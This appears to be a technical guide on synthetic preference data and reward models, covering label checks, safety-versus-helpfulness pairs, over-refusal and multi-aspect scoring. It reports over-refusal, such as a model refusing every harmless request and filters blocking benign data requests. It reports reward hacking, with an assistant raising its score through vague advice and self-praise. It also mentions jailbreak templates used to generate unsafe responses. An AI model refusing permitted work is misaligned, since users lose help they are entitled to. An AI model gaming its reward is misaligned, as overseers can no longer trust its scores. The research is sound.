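Pathmanathan and Huang started the search from the 5% of training pairs that the reward model found easiest, because earlier work suggested that such pairs strongly influence training. The new pairs made each dataset about 10% larger. They then tested whether the reward model stayed accurate when another model padded the test responses, repeated harmful phrases, misspelled harmful words or put them in capitals. Retraining helped on average, but not when harmful words were in capitals.

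On unaltered responses, accuracy fell from 63.28% to 62.69% on HH-RLHF and from 68.75% to 67.01% on BeaverTails, another safety dataset. Each test set had 512 pairs, so the drops amount to about 3 and 9 extra mistakes and could be due to chance.

The search has the same weakness as Crome's filter: it selects pairs where the reward model's scores contradict the intended label, and in some of them the scores will be right. A language model trained on people's preferences still writes bad responses, and a search for low scores will tend to find them. Pathmanathan and Huang suggest having people label the new pairs, but did not do this because of the cost. It would be a good use of a limited annotation budget, since there are only a few thousand pairs and the scores and labels conflict in all of them.

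### Check the pairs before training

**Length ratio.** The quickest check is to divide the length of each winner by the length of its loser. Counted in words, the first two warfarin edits have ratios of about 1.7 and 1.8, and the version with replaced sentences has a ratio of 1.0. The developer should check the median ratio and the share of pairs in which the winner is longer, separately for each aspect, because the overall median could be near 1 even if the winner is always longer in completeness pairs and always shorter in conciseness pairs.

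The preferred response doesn't have to be longer in exactly half of the pairs (it was longer in about 55% of the OLMo 2 preference mix). If it is longer in 85% of the synthetic pairs, the developer could replace some deletions with edits that preserve length, or add pairs in which the rejected response contains padding.

To check for other surface differences, the developer can next train a logistic regression, a simple classifier, to predict the winner from differences in length, bullet points, headings, bold text, exclamation marks and common phrases. The prompt should not be an input. All pairs from the same prompt should be kept together in either the training set or the test set, or the classifier may score well because some responses appear in both.

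Accuracy near 50% means these features reveal little about the label. Higher accuracy needs to be compared with accuracy on human-labelled pairs, because style can predict human preferences too. If the classifier reaches 58% on human-labelled pairs and 80% on synthetic ones, the editing process has probably added a shortcut, and the classifier's weights will show which features are responsible. The developer can also train the classifier to predict which response was edited.

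The pairs that the classifier gets wrong are a useful test for the finished reward model. In these pairs, the style features favor the rejected response, so a reward model that relies on the same features will do badly on them. A large network may still find patterns that a simple classifier misses.

People should also judge a sample of the pairs without knowing the intended labels. In *Bidirectional Preference Synthesis*, three annotators judged each of 200 pairs, seeing only the new prompt and the two responses in random order. The majority judgment matched the intended label for 99.0% of the pairs. The annotators also found that 91.0% of the new prompts sounded natural and that 0.5% revealed the response.

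For edited pairs, the developer could ask reviewers which response is better, on which aspects the two differ, and which one looks edited. The answers about aspects show whether the edit changed aspects other than its target. If reviewers can pick out the edited response much more than half the time, a reward model probably can too. High agreement on which response is better isn't enough, because reviewers would also agree if the edit had crudely damaged the response.

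## Building pairs for safety and helpfulness, which can conflict

Suppose an assistant answers the warfarin question with "I'm sorry, but I can't give medical advice. Please ask your doctor." The reply contains nothing dangerous, so it may beat the full answer on safety, but it clearly loses on helpfulness. (It may not even be the safer reply, since someone who has already taken ibuprofen learns nothing about the signs of bleeding.)

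When someone makes a harmful request, such as asking for malware, the response that does exactly what they asked is also the least safe. A language model told to make a refusal "worse" could write a ruder refusal or supply the malware, and one told to make it "more helpful" could also supply the malware. Before asking for an edit, the developer therefore has to decide whether the prompt is harmful and which aspect should change.

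### Four cases

The right edit depends on the type of prompt and on whether the first response answers or refuses:

| Prompt | First response | Second response to generate | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refusal | An answer that supplies the harmful content | First |
| Harmful | Answer | A refusal, with a safer alternative if there is one | Second |
| Harmless | Answer | A needless refusal | First |
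| Harmless | Refusal | A direct, complete answer | Second |

NVIDIA built safety pairs for the reward model behind *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), an open language model. For harmful prompts, it produced rejected responses by using jailbreak templates (wordings that get around a model's safety training), or by asking directly and using a classifier to pick out the harmful replies. For harmless prompts, it produced rejected responses with templates that make a model refuse. Five open models wrote the candidate chosen and rejected responses, and NVIDIA kept one random pair per prompt after filtering.

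Because refusals are preferred on harmful prompts and rejected on harmless ones, a reward model can't predict the label from "I'm sorry" alone. It could still learn only to recognise harmful prompts and refusals, without learning what makes either kind of response good. The usual benchmark, *RewardBench* (2024), would not reveal this. In its safety category, where Crome gained 12 points, the rejected response is always a full or partial refusal when the prompt is harmless and always complies when the prompt is harmful. A training set should therefore also compare refusals with other refusals and answers with other answers.

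### Include enough needless refusals

Safety data with too few examples of bad refusals can train a model to refuse harmless requests. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes a reward model that OpenAI trained partly on safety data from experienced annotators, who collected four responses to each prompt and rated them from 1 to 7. The language model trained with it refused every harmless request in the evaluation set. Only a third of the harmless prompts had a low-rated refusal among their responses, so the data contained three times as many examples of good refusals as bad ones.

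If a reward model scored responses only by whether they were refusals, and refusals won three out of four comparisons, its loss would be lowest when refusals scored log 3, or about 1.1, higher than answers. OpenAI's reward model also took the prompts as input, but it still scored needless refusals almost the same as helpful answers. Safety data made up only 1% of its training set.

Mu and colleagues' language model refused everything. To fix this, they replaced one of the weaker responses to every harmless prompt with a refusal from a list of about 50. The retrained language model no longer refused everything, but it still refused about 15% of harmless requests in a human evaluation.

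A list of stock refusals also misses many ways an assistant can fail to help. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) counts a response as a refusal if it looks helpful but withholds the core information. Such a response to the warfarin question might be "It's always wise to keep a list of your medicines and discuss it with a professional." A filter that searches for "I can't" would miss it. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) has a five-point scale from a direct answer, through hedging and plain refusal, to a reply that scolds the user or ends the conversation. A developer could ask for needless refusals at several points on this scale, and the milder ones would make harder pairs.

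Prompts near the boundary between harmful and harmless need as much care as the refusals. Some only look harmful, such as "How to kill a python process", an example from *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) about stopping a computer program. Others look routine but carry real risk. *AMARIS* (2026), which presents a system for revising the criteria used to reward a language model, includes a medical case in which a broad penalty on refusals had led to unsafe behaviour on high-risk dosing questions. The revised criteria penalise a refusal only if the question is clearly benign and the reply offers no next steps or reason for caution. They also reward standard guidance that says when to seek help, which the full warfarin answer provides.

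Matched prompts can make the boundary between harmless and harmful requests clearer. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) writes two prompts on each topic, one asking for facts or history and the other for something like propaganda or incitement. Of the harmful prompts, 40% are clear cases, 40% are borderline and 20% are mixed. A developer could also reverse the pairs, as *Bidirectional Preference Synthesis* does, so that the same refusal is rejected under the harmless prompt and preferred under the harmful one.

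### OpenAI's rule-based rewards

Another weakness of the human safety data was that annotators filled gaps in their instructions with their own preferences. When ranking responses to requests about self-harm, some favoured those with a US suicide hotline number, which would not help users elsewhere. Mu and colleagues replaced this data with explicit rules about when and how to refuse.

The policy assigns each type of request one of three responses. The model should decline requests for criminal advice with a short apology. For requests about self-harm, it should acknowledge the user's emotional state and decline to give methods. It should comply with harmless requests, including borderline ones such as classifying hateful text.

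For each prompt, a language model trained only to be helpful then writes four responses with specified behaviours. If the policy calls for a firm refusal, they are:

- one ideal refusal;
- two flawed refusals, with randomly chosen faults such as judgmental language or an illogical change of subject;
- one response containing the harmful content.

An automatic check tests whether each response has the intended traits, and the model regenerates any that fail. The rules rank the ideal refusal first and the harmful response last. If the two flawed refusals tie, one prompt gives five ordered pairs. Two of those pairs compare one refusal with another, a comparison the four cases leave out.

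This is preference-conditioned generation in all but name, but Mu and colleagues did not train a reward model on the results. They used them to fit a small correction to an existing one:

total reward = reward model's score + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + …

Each φ is a number from a separate grading model, such as the probability that a response is judgmental. Fitting chooses the weights w so that the total follows the ranking. Each response type has only about 20 weights, so fitting takes minutes on a laptop. However, the grader has to be accurate. On 518 human-labelled responses, the largest grading model was right about 94% of the time and the smallest 44%.

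The researchers then judged responses from three language models without knowing which model wrote them:

| Training | No disallowed content | Harmless requests not refused |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 93.6% | 98.1% |
| With human safety data | 100.0% | 84.7% |
| With rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% |

Training with rules avoided most needless refusals but gave up some safety. In an automatic test on unsafe prompts from real users, the model trained with rules produced disallowed content 4.0% of the time, compared with 0.2% for the one trained on human safety data. Mu and colleagues prefer their method partly because turning instructions into reward-model data can lose information, as their first attempt had shown. Edited pairs can lose information in the same way.

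### Partial answers

OpenAI says it had used rule-based rewards since the launch of GPT-4, according to The Decoder's *Rule-Based Rewards*. Its later work moved away from a strict choice between answering and refusing. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) illustrates why with OpenAI's o3 model, which fully answered a technical question about igniting fireworks material from a distance, then refused a more suspicious-sounding request for the same information.

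Their alternative, which OpenAI used for GPT-5, judges the response instead of the user's apparent intent. The model can answer in full, give general guidance without dangerous details, or decline and suggest something safer. The reward is

reward = helpfulness × safety

with both scores between 0 and 1. Helpfulness includes indirect help, such as a constructive alternative. Suppose detailed instructions score 1.0 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, a bare refusal scores 0.1 and 1.0, and general guidance scores 0.6 and 1.0. Their rewards are then 0, 0.1 and 0.6, so the guidance wins.

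Yuan and colleagues compared this with refusal training in two models that were otherwise alike. Outside reviewers, who had not seen OpenAI's policy, rated 90% of the new model's responses safe, compared with 87% of the refusal-trained model's. The reviewers found the new model's response more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%. In the automatic evaluation, however, the new model was slightly less safe on malicious requests for illicit help.

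When a request could have either a legitimate or a harmful purpose, one good response that gives general guidance can provide two pairs. The developer can ask for one version that is less safe because it adds dangerous detail, and another that is less helpful because it only refuses. The good response is preferred in both pairs, so a reward model trained on them has to learn more than whether to refuse.

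### Join a harmful request to a harmless one

A prompt can also contain both kinds of request. Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion* that models trade helpfulness for safety partly because of the prompts in safety datasets. If a prompt asks only for something harmful, even the best safe response can't help the user much. When they sampled responses to such prompts, more than 30% got the lowest helpfulness score, and sampling 64 responses per prompt instead of 16 made little difference.

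Their method, MORA, creates prompts that leave room for a response to be both safe and useful:

1. It finds safety prompts whose responses average less than 3.5 out of 5 for helpfulness, and matches each with a random ordinary request.
2. A language model combines the two into one natural message, in four different versions.
3. The model being trained writes eight responses to each version. A classifier, Llama Guard, marks each response safe or unsafe, and a Skywork reward model scores it.
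4. MORA discards any version whose eight responses are all safe or all unsafe. From the rest, it picks the one with the largest margin between the highest-scoring safe response and the lowest-scoring unsafe response.
5. Those two responses become the preferred and rejected halves of the pair.

In one test case for MORA, a user asks how to balance the equation for burning methane and then, "by the way", how to make a bomb. The original model started to answer both questions. The model trained with MORA worked through the equation and declined to explain how to make a bomb.

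Choosing the largest margin can produce a pair whose rejected response is worse on both aspects, because the unsafe response with the lowest reward may also get the chemistry wrong. A reward model would learn little from such a pair about how to choose when safety and helpfulness conflict. The pair is also easy to judge, and He and colleagues found that the widest quality gaps gave the worst results. A developer who edits responses could do better by starting from the response that answers the chemistry question and declines the rest. One edit would add the bomb instructions and leave the chemistry unchanged, and another would refuse both requests.

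Huang and colleagues used 5,856 joined prompts in place of ordinary safety data. They trained language models with DPO. Harmlessness is the share of responses to AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, that Llama Guard marked safe. The helpfulness win rate comes from an AI judge's comparisons on ordinary instructions. For training on safety and helpfulness data together, the results include:

| Method | Harmless responses | Helpfulness win rate |
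|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 46.73% | 50.00% |
| Plain DPO | 56.15% | 71.05% |
| RSDPO-W (selects pairs by reward) | 94.03% | 70.06% |
| MO-ODPO (puts preference weights in the prompt) | 95.00% | 69.06% |
| MORA | 96.54% | 79.13% |

MORA's main advantage over the two strongest alternatives is in helpfulness. Huang and colleagues give MORA's average as 86.67%, but its two scores average 87.84%, so at least one of the three numbers is wrong. They did not test whether the model refuses harmless requests that look harmful, a common side effect of safety training. They also used Llama Guard both to select the training pairs and to grade the harmlessness test, so any systematic errors it makes would affect both.

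Safety and helpfulness still conflicted when Huang and colleagues trained for one after the other. The win rate was 73.23% with safety first and helpfulness second, and 64.38% in the reverse order, with harmlessness above 99% both times. They call the method robust to training order because its average stayed well above that of plain DPO, but helpfulness seems to be considerably lower when safety training comes last.

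### Don't let the author give away the label

*More is Less* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the strongest warning about where the responses in synthetic safety pairs come from. The study trained six Llama, Mistral and Qwen models, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, to compare seven ways of making pairs from the same 10,000 prompts. It then sent each model 100 harmful requests from AdvBench and had GPT-4o rate the replies from 1 to 5, counting only a 5 as a successful attack.

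| Preferred response | Rejected response | Average attack success | Range across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing dataset's preferred response | Model's own | 57% | 31–69% |
| Larger model's | Model's own | 55% | 33–69% |
| GPT-4o's | Model's own | 54% | 30–66% |
| Best of six similar-sized models | Worst of the same six | 28% | 3–45% |
| Existing human-labelled pair | Existing human-labelled pair | 26% | 4–41% |
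| Best of 11 models | Worst of the same 11 | 22% | 4–39% |
| Model's own best | Model's own worst | 14% | 1–29% |

A reward model chose the responses listed in the table as best or worst. Each of the six models was safest after training on pairs made entirely from its own responses. When the preferred responses came from a stronger model instead, attacks succeeded about four times as often.

The problem did not show up in average scores on general benchmarks. When Wang and colleagues used the same methods on ordinary chat prompts, each model's average score on five knowledge and reasoning tests varied by no more than 2 percentage points between methods. Some individual test scores changed more. Compared with training on the original pairs, using GPT-4o's responses as the winners lowered one Mistral model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by 10 points and raised its TruthfulQA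 score by 11.

Wang and colleagues suspect the same kind of shortcut as He and colleagues, in which the models learn to recognise who wrote a response. They trained a linear classifier, which adds up weighted features of a response, to tell preferred responses from rejected ones. When GPT-4o had written all the preferred responses, the classifier separated the two sides almost perfectly, and the DPO loss fell close to zero within a few steps. When the model itself had written both sides, the classifier's scores overlapped and the loss fell slowly. Across all the datasets, attacks succeeded least often when the pairs were moderately separable. Wang and colleagues suggest that models learn surface features from very easy pairs, while pairs that are very hard to separate may differ too little in safety.

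They didn't identify the features. In one setup, attack success was 51% at first, 49% after matching the average length of the two sides, 60% after removing formatting artifacts, and 53% after matching relevance scores. With 100 test requests, these differences could all be due to chance, but none of the controls came close to solving the problem.

Another explanation is wrong labels. In the three worst methods, the source alone decides the winner, so GPT-4o's response wins even if the smaller model gave an equally safe one. When a reward model chose both responses from a pool of 11 models, attack success was 22%, compared with 14% for a model's own responses and 54% for GPT-4o's. Mixing responses from different models therefore seems to do much less harm when the source doesn't determine the label. The experiment doesn't separate the benefit of better labels from the benefit of removing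 the shortcut.

The exact ranking is also uncertain. Wang and colleagues report a second, keyword-based measure of attack success, which counts responses without stock refusal phrases as successes. It gives an average of 54% for the models' own responses and 36% for the pool of 11, reversing their order. This measure is crude, since a model can decline without using a familiar phrase, but fixed pairings with a stronger author still do worst on it. The requests also used no jailbreak techniques, and a model that refused everything would have had a perfect score.

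### What carries over to edited pairs

*More is Less* studies language models trained directly with DPO. Wang and colleagues did not train new reward models on these pairs, so their attack rates can't be used to predict how much the pairs would degrade a reward model.

The shortcut itself should carry over, because DPO uses the same loss as a Bradley-Terry reward model. It takes a response's score to be

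r = β · log(probability after training / probability before training)

where β is a constant. If the author predicts the winner, either kind of model can lower its loss by learning to recognise the author. Other effects of DPO may not carry over. It changes how likely the model is to write the training responses, and imitating a stronger model's style could do harm of its own. A reward model only scores text.

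Drawing both sides of edited pairs from the same set of models, as NVIDIA did, should weaken this shortcut if each model supplies about as many preferred responses as rejected ones. If only one model will write unsafe text, the developer can have that model reword the safe response too, without changing its content.

On harmful prompts alone, refusals should be easy to tell from harmful answers, so high separability isn't necessarily a sign of bad pairs. The style classifier described earlier is therefore more useful on a balanced set that includes needless refusals. If it can still predict the winner there without seeing the prompt, something other than refusal reveals the label.

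### Store and review the unsafe text

Many models refuse to write the unsafe response in a pair. *RUBAS* (2026), a study of safety in AI agents, reports that the safety filters on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 often blocked the study's data requests, even though they were for examples of safe behaviour. If an editing model refuses and nobody notices, the dataset will contain a safe refusal labelled as the unsafe response. Developers should check every response labelled unsafe for refusals before training.

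AI judges can also decline to label an example. In *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026), a second judge agreed with the first on 95.2% of the refusal labels it checked, but it failed to return some judgments for safety reasons. A filter should send such cases to a person, because dropping them would probably remove the most sensitive examples.

Text that deliberately contains harmful content also needs stricter handling than ordinary training data. These are sensible precautions:

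- Generate only as much as the reward model needs. Leave out working details for weapons and other severe harms, and exclude material that may be illegal to create or keep, such as sexual content about children.
- Give each response its own permanent safety label. Mu and colleagues reused their ideal responses to train a language model by imitation, and a mix-up at that step would teach the model to write the unsafe ones.
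- Encrypt the unsafe responses, store them apart from the rest of the data, and log who opens them. Set a deletion date, and don't include them in a public release by default.
- Let reviewers choose which topics they are willing to read, skip any item without giving a reason, and stop when they want. Hide the text until they click on it, keep sessions short, and offer professional support.
- Show reviewers only what the question requires. Someone checking whether a response refused may need just the first few sentences, while a question about whether technical instructions are dangerous should go to a specialist.

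## Training the reward model to give one score or a score for each aspect

RMBoost varies several aspects of quality in its data, but its reward model gives each response a single score. "Multi-aspect" refers to the instructions for writing the response pairs. Shen and colleagues train the model on those pairs with the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss, which uses only the overall label, so it can't score a response's safety and completeness separately.

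The same pairs can train a model that scores each aspect, provided the developer recorded which aspect each edit changed. Developers can choose from four designs:

| Design | What the data must contain | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| One score | An overall label for each pair | Works with any preference data | Hides how the aspects trade off |
| A separate model for each aspect | Enough pairs for every aspect | An aspect can be added or retrained alone | Several models to run, and merging them can lose accuracy |
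| One model with several outputs | Ratings or labels by aspect, with gaps allowed | Separate scores at little extra cost | The scores can overlap, and someone has to weight them |
| One model that reads the criterion | Similar responses labelled under different criteria | Can apply new criteria without retraining | The model may ignore or misapply the criterion |

### One score from all the pairs

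Pooling the pairs is the simplest design and the least affected by edits that change more than the intended aspect. If an edit meant to damage clarity also removes a fact, the overall label is still right.

The drawback of a single score is that the training data determines the trade-off between aspects, often by accident. Suppose a reward model adds a fixed amount to the score for each point of helpfulness and each point of safety, and each edited pair differs by one point on only one of them. If 90% of the helpfulness labels are correct, the loss is lowest when a point of helpfulness adds log(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2. If 80% of the safety labels are correct, a point of safety adds log(0.8/0.2), or about 1.4. Helpfulness then counts about 1.6 times as much as safety, only because its labels were more accurate.

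A real network is more flexible than this, but it still can't learn which aspect should take priority when two conflict if each training pair changes only one aspect. Learning this requires pairs in which one response is safer and the other is more helpful, with labels that follow a deliberate policy.

Developers can still check a single-score model aspect by aspect. On UltraFeedback, which has ratings for separate aspects, Shen and colleagues found that RMBoost's data improved honesty most (by 1.67 rating points) and verbalised calibration least (by 0.12). No aspect declined, which they take as a sign of good data, but they don't explain how they got a rating for each aspect from a single-score model.

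### A separate model for each aspect

*LexReward* (Cai, Dai and colleagues, 2026) trains three reward models for Chinese legal text. One scores style, meaning how closely the wording resembles real court documents. Another scores "elements", meaning whether the response has the right parties, facts, statutes and decision. The third scores the chain of reasoning.

Their pairs did not come from edits. Five language models answered each question, and a set of rules and an AI judge scored every answer on each dimension. Answers with different scores on a dimension became pairs for that dimension's model. All three models started from the same 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, so Cai and colleagues could then merge them by adding up what each had learned:

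merged parameters = original parameters + style changes + element changes + chain changes

Each dimension below has a different test, so the results are comparable only within a row. Style is measured by pairwise accuracy, and the other two by the average benchmark score of the answers the reward model picked from five candidates.

| Dimension | Random choice | General reward model | Dimension's own model | Merged model |
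|---|---|---|---|---|
| Style | 50.00 | 78.50 | 81.75 | 69.75 |
| Elements | 49.63 | 68.04 | 66.32 | 65.77 |
| Chain | 45.41 | 50.19 | 50.46 | 46.84 |

Cai and colleagues tried merging the three sets of parameter changes because the sets hardly overlapped (their average cosine similarity was at most 0.03, where 1 would mean the same direction). Merging kept 97% of the improvement over random choice for elements, but only 62% for style and 28% for chain. Changes that look unrelated can evidently still interfere in the same network.

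The merged model also gives only one score, so it loses the separate scores that were a reason for training three models. A developer who wants separate scores has to run all three models on every response.

The general model in the table, from the Skywork family, did better than the specialist on elements and almost as well on chain, but it was trained on far more data. Before training a model for one aspect, a developer should check how well an existing reward model already scores that aspect.

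### One model with several outputs

A single network can also produce several scores at once. The standard recipe comes from HelpSteer2, whose annotators rated each response on five attributes. As *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (Ahrabian, Jandaghi et al., 2025) describes it, the model first learns to predict the five ratings by minimising squared error. A search then tries different weights for the five scores, in steps of 0.05, and keeps the combination that best reproduces people's overall choices on a validation set. Some weights can be negative, so the search can penalise an attribute such as verbosity.

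ArmoRM, another early model of this kind, predicts 19 attributes gathered from several datasets. A small additional network, called a gate, sets the weight of each attribute based on the prompt. *Mecellem Models* (2026) uses the same arrangement for Turkish legal text, with five scores and weights that add up to 1. *Multi-Head ProbeRM* (2026) uses no gate and takes a plain average of five scores.

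Edited pairs need a different loss because they have no ratings. They show only which response is better, and usually on just one or two aspects. The developer can apply the Bradley-Terry loss to each aspect that has a label and skip the others:

loss = sum over pairs, and over the labelled aspects k of each pair, of −log sigmoid(r_k(better on k) − r_k(worse on k))

Here r_k is the model's score for aspect k. Suppose the warfarin answer and the version without its bleeding warning are labeled only for safety. If the model gives them safety scores of 2.0 and 1.0, the loss is 0.31, whatever their completeness scores are. If one response in a pair is safer and the other is more helpful, the safer one is the "better" response in the safety term and the "worse" one in the helpfulness term, so the labels don't contradict each other.

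Skipping an aspect that has no label places no constraint on its scores, unlike labeling it a tie, which trains the model to score both responses similarly on that aspect. If reviewers confirm that an edit left completeness unchanged, the developer can apply Crome's loss for tied pairs to the completeness scores alone.

Aspects with many labels can dominate the training of the shared network. Dividing each aspect's loss by its number of labels reduces this. *IntelliAsk* (2026), which scores research questions on effort, evidence and grounding, avoids the problem by freezing the language model and training only a small output module for each aspect. Training one module then doesn't affect the others, but each module can use only the information the frozen model already provides.

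The evidence that several scores work better than one is mixed. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) reports that, on prompts unlike the training data, attribute scores help prevent reward hacking, in which a language model earns higher scores without writing better responses. But in its best-of-N test, a weak multi-attribute model did worse than an ordinary single-score one. The paper recommends training both kinds of score together, since overall preferences are plentiful and attribute ratings are expensive.

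*Pragma-VL* (2026) compared reward models for safety and helpfulness in a system that reads both images and text. Training with a single-output reward model made the system far worse, while training with a parallel-output version worked well. A drop that large looks more like a failed training run than a limit of single scores, which work well in many other systems.

### When one aspect leaks into another's score

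Leakage happens when an edit meant to change one aspect also changes others, as when Crome's clarity edit removed an explanation. If a reward model is trained on many such pairs, its clarity score will partly measure completeness.

If the clarity score also falls when a response is less complete, the total score counts completeness twice. Suppose both scores have a weight of 0.5, and the clarity score falls by 0.6 whenever the completeness score falls by 1. Removing a fact that lowers completeness by 1 without making the response less clear should lower the total by 0.5, but it lowers it by 0.8. Completeness then affects the total more than clarity does, even though the developer gave them equal weights.

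The developer can measure leakage by taking edits that reviewers agree changed only one aspect and checking how much each score moves. If removing the alternative painkiller from the warfarin answer lowers the safety score almost as much as the completeness score, the two outputs are not separate. The ties described above are the most direct remedy, because they train the safety output to ignore that change. Training on edits that replace text instead of deleting it should also help, since the outputs often all respond to length.

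Some overlap between aspect scores is legitimate. For example, leaving out a bleeding warning makes an answer both less safe and less helpful to the person asking. The aim is for each score to follow its definition, even if the scores are correlated.

### Choose the weights or set a minimum

Even perfect scores for each aspect don't determine which response is better overall. Suppose two responses get these scores out of 5:

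| Response | Helpfulness | Safety | Total with weights 0.7 and 0.3 | Total with weights 0.8 and 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.0 | 2.0 | 3.40 | **3.60** |
| B | 3.2 | 4.5 | **3.59** | 3.46 |

The winner changes when the weight on helpfulness passes about 0.76. The right weight depends on what the assistant is for, so more accurate scores would not determine it. A company that runs a medical assistant could reasonably choose different weights from one that runs a tool for novelists.

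Combining aspect scores into one score always means choosing weights, even if nobody discusses the choice. A plain average, for example, weights every aspect equally. In Ahrabian and colleagues' search, the weights depend on the judgements of the people who labelled the validation set. A gate's weights also depend on labellers' judgements, but they vary by prompt, which makes sense if safety matters more for a question about medicines than for a poem. However, the wording of a request can then change how much safety counts, so a harmful request presented as fiction might get the weights for fiction.

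Weights of 0.7 and 0.3 also mean little unless the scores share a scale. Ratings from 1 to 5 share one, but scores learned from pairwise comparisons don't, because an aspect with cleaner labels gets a wider spread of scores. The developer should rescale these scores before weighting them, for example so that each aspect has the same spread on a fixed set of responses.

Instead of weighing safety against the other aspects, the developer can set a minimum safety score. If the developer rejects any response that scores below 3, A loses whatever the weights are. The rule needs a fallback for prompts where every response fails, such as choosing the safest one. Safety scores must also mean the same thing for every prompt. Training on pairs alone can't ensure this, because each pair compares two responses to the same prompt. A model could add 2 points to every safety score on medical prompts without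 changing its loss. The developer therefore needs some responses that people have marked as acceptable or unacceptable in order to choose the minimum.

Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences*, use a softer version for the AI search tool of RedNote, a Chinese social platform. They separate essential requirements, such as factual grounding, from desirable qualities, such as conciseness. Experts set the weights for the desirable qualities. The reward is

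reward = gate × weighted average of the desirable scores

gate = [product over the m essential scores s of (s + 0.01)/1.01]^(1/m)

All scores run from 0 to 1. If every essential score is 1, the gate is 1 and has no effect. If one of two essential scores is 0 and the other is 1, the gate falls to 0.10. But if one of six is 0 and the rest are 1, the gate is still 0.46, so a response that completely fails one requirement keeps almost half of its reward. Adding requirements therefore reduces the penalty for failing any one of them. Using the lowest essential score as the gate would avoid this, though it would give less guidance about the others.

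Wu and colleagues trained one language model with the gate and another with a plain weighted sum. The gated version scored higher on six of seven groups of criteria, with the largest difference in use of evidence (0.71 against 0.59). The same reward system that trained the models also graded them, but in a separate blind comparison, human experts preferred the gated version's answers to those of other baselines. The individual scores came from rules and AI judges, so the experiment tests how scores are combined, not a reward model with several trained outputs.

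### Give the model the criterion when it scores

A reward model with fixed outputs can score only the aspects its developers chose before training. A more flexible design includes the scoring criterion in the input, along with the prompt and the response.

Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *SALMON*, introduced a reward model of this kind:

1. A language model writes two responses to each prompt and judges them separately under each of several written principles, such as honesty or conciseness. The difference between its log probabilities for the two verdicts serves as the size of its preference.
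2. For each training example, the researchers pick some of the principles at random and reverse a few. The reverse of "concise", for instance, asks for a response that avoids answering the question.
3. The principle with the largest preference sets the label for the pair.
4. The reward model learns to predict that label from the prompt, the responses and the chosen principles.

Reversing the principles makes the label depend on them, much as reversing the prompts in *Bidirectional Preference Synthesis* makes the label depend on the prompt. The rule in step 3 is cruder because it teaches the model to follow the most obvious difference between two responses, which may not be the most important one. For example, if one response is much more concise and the other is slightly more ethical and slightly more honest, conciseness determines the label.

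When Sun and colleagues used the reward model to train an assistant, the assistant learned to raise its score by giving vague advice, praising its own answers and adding unnecessary lessons. They wrote a new principle against each habit, kept using the same reward model, and reported a marked effect. With a reward model that couldn't follow new principles, they would have needed new preference pairs.

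Edited pairs suit this design if the developer recorded which aspect each edit changed. For example, the original warfarin answer is preferred over the version without a bleeding warning when the input contains the definition of safety, but the version without the warning is preferred when the input says "prefer the shorter answer". The training data should contain both kinds of example.

Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *RewardAnything*, tested whether a model could follow principles it had never seen. They wrote 200, used 150 for training and kept 50 for a benchmark, RABench. Their 8-billion-parameter model reads a principle and a list of responses, reasons in writing, and then scores and ranks the whole list. These are pairwise accuracies on RABench:

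| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 82.5% |
| RewardAnything | 81.9% |
| RewardAnything without written reasoning | 73.9% |
| Qwen3-8B, before this training | 71.3% |
| Same training, without the principles | 67.4% |
| Same data, learned by imitation instead of reinforcement learning | 62.3% |

The gap of 14.5 points between training with and without principles shows that the model uses them. The near tie with GPT-4.1 is harder to interpret because GPT-4.1 was one of the four AI judges whose agreement determined the correct rankings, and RewardAnything's training labels came from a similar process. Two people checked every ranking and the researchers kept only those both accepted, but people may accept a proposed ranking that they would not have produced themselves.

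Yu and colleagues found that principles worked best when they stated priorities and gave structured rules. For example, "a response that omits a serious risk loses, however helpful it is otherwise" specifies how to trade safety against helpfulness, while "be safe and helpful" leaves that to the model. The developer still has to choose the weights or the minimum, but expresses them in words.

A model can also write its own criteria. *Generative Reward Modeling via Synthetic Criteria Preference Learning* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces SyncPL, in which a language model lists up to ten criteria for a prompt, writes a scoring guide for each and uses it to score both responses. Training then favours the criteria that separate the responses most and removes scores that conflict with the majority or the human label. An 8-billion-parameter model trained this way to reason through several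 criteria in one pass reached 84.2% on RewardBench, compared with 79.3% for the model it built on.

When the model chooses the criteria, the developer gives up that choice. In Liang and colleagues' analysis of errors on chat prompts, 60% came from the model preferring the shorter response. In one case, the user asked who created Superman. The model preferred a one-sentence answer because the longer one added details the user hadn't requested, but the benchmark counted the longer answer as better. Either choice is defensible, and a criterion from the developer would have determined which was correct.

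### Do reward models adapt to what the user asks for?

Even a single-score model takes the prompt as input, so it should be able to change its ranking when the user states a different preference. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tests 24 reward models on this with a benchmark of 1,097 cases. For each case, language models wrote four responses to the same prompt in different styles, and a model then wrote a version of the prompt to suit each response. For a question about armed robbery, one version asks for a precise legal definition and another asks for an explanation suited to teenagers at a safety workshop.

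Each response is the right choice for only one of the four versions. A reward model that ignored the differences between versions would therefore get exactly 50% of pairs right and pick the best of the four responses 25% of the time. Zhou and Li also reworded each version twice to see whether the ranking stayed the same.

| Reward model | Pairwise accuracy | Best of four | Same ranking after rewording |
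|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (8B), one score | 69.97% | 49.16% | 57.95% |
| Qwen3-235B, ranks all four together | 69.77% | 49.27% | 16.34% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, ranks all four together | 67.83% | 46.75% | 10.08% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, scores each alone | 52.51% | 29.15% | 42.26% |

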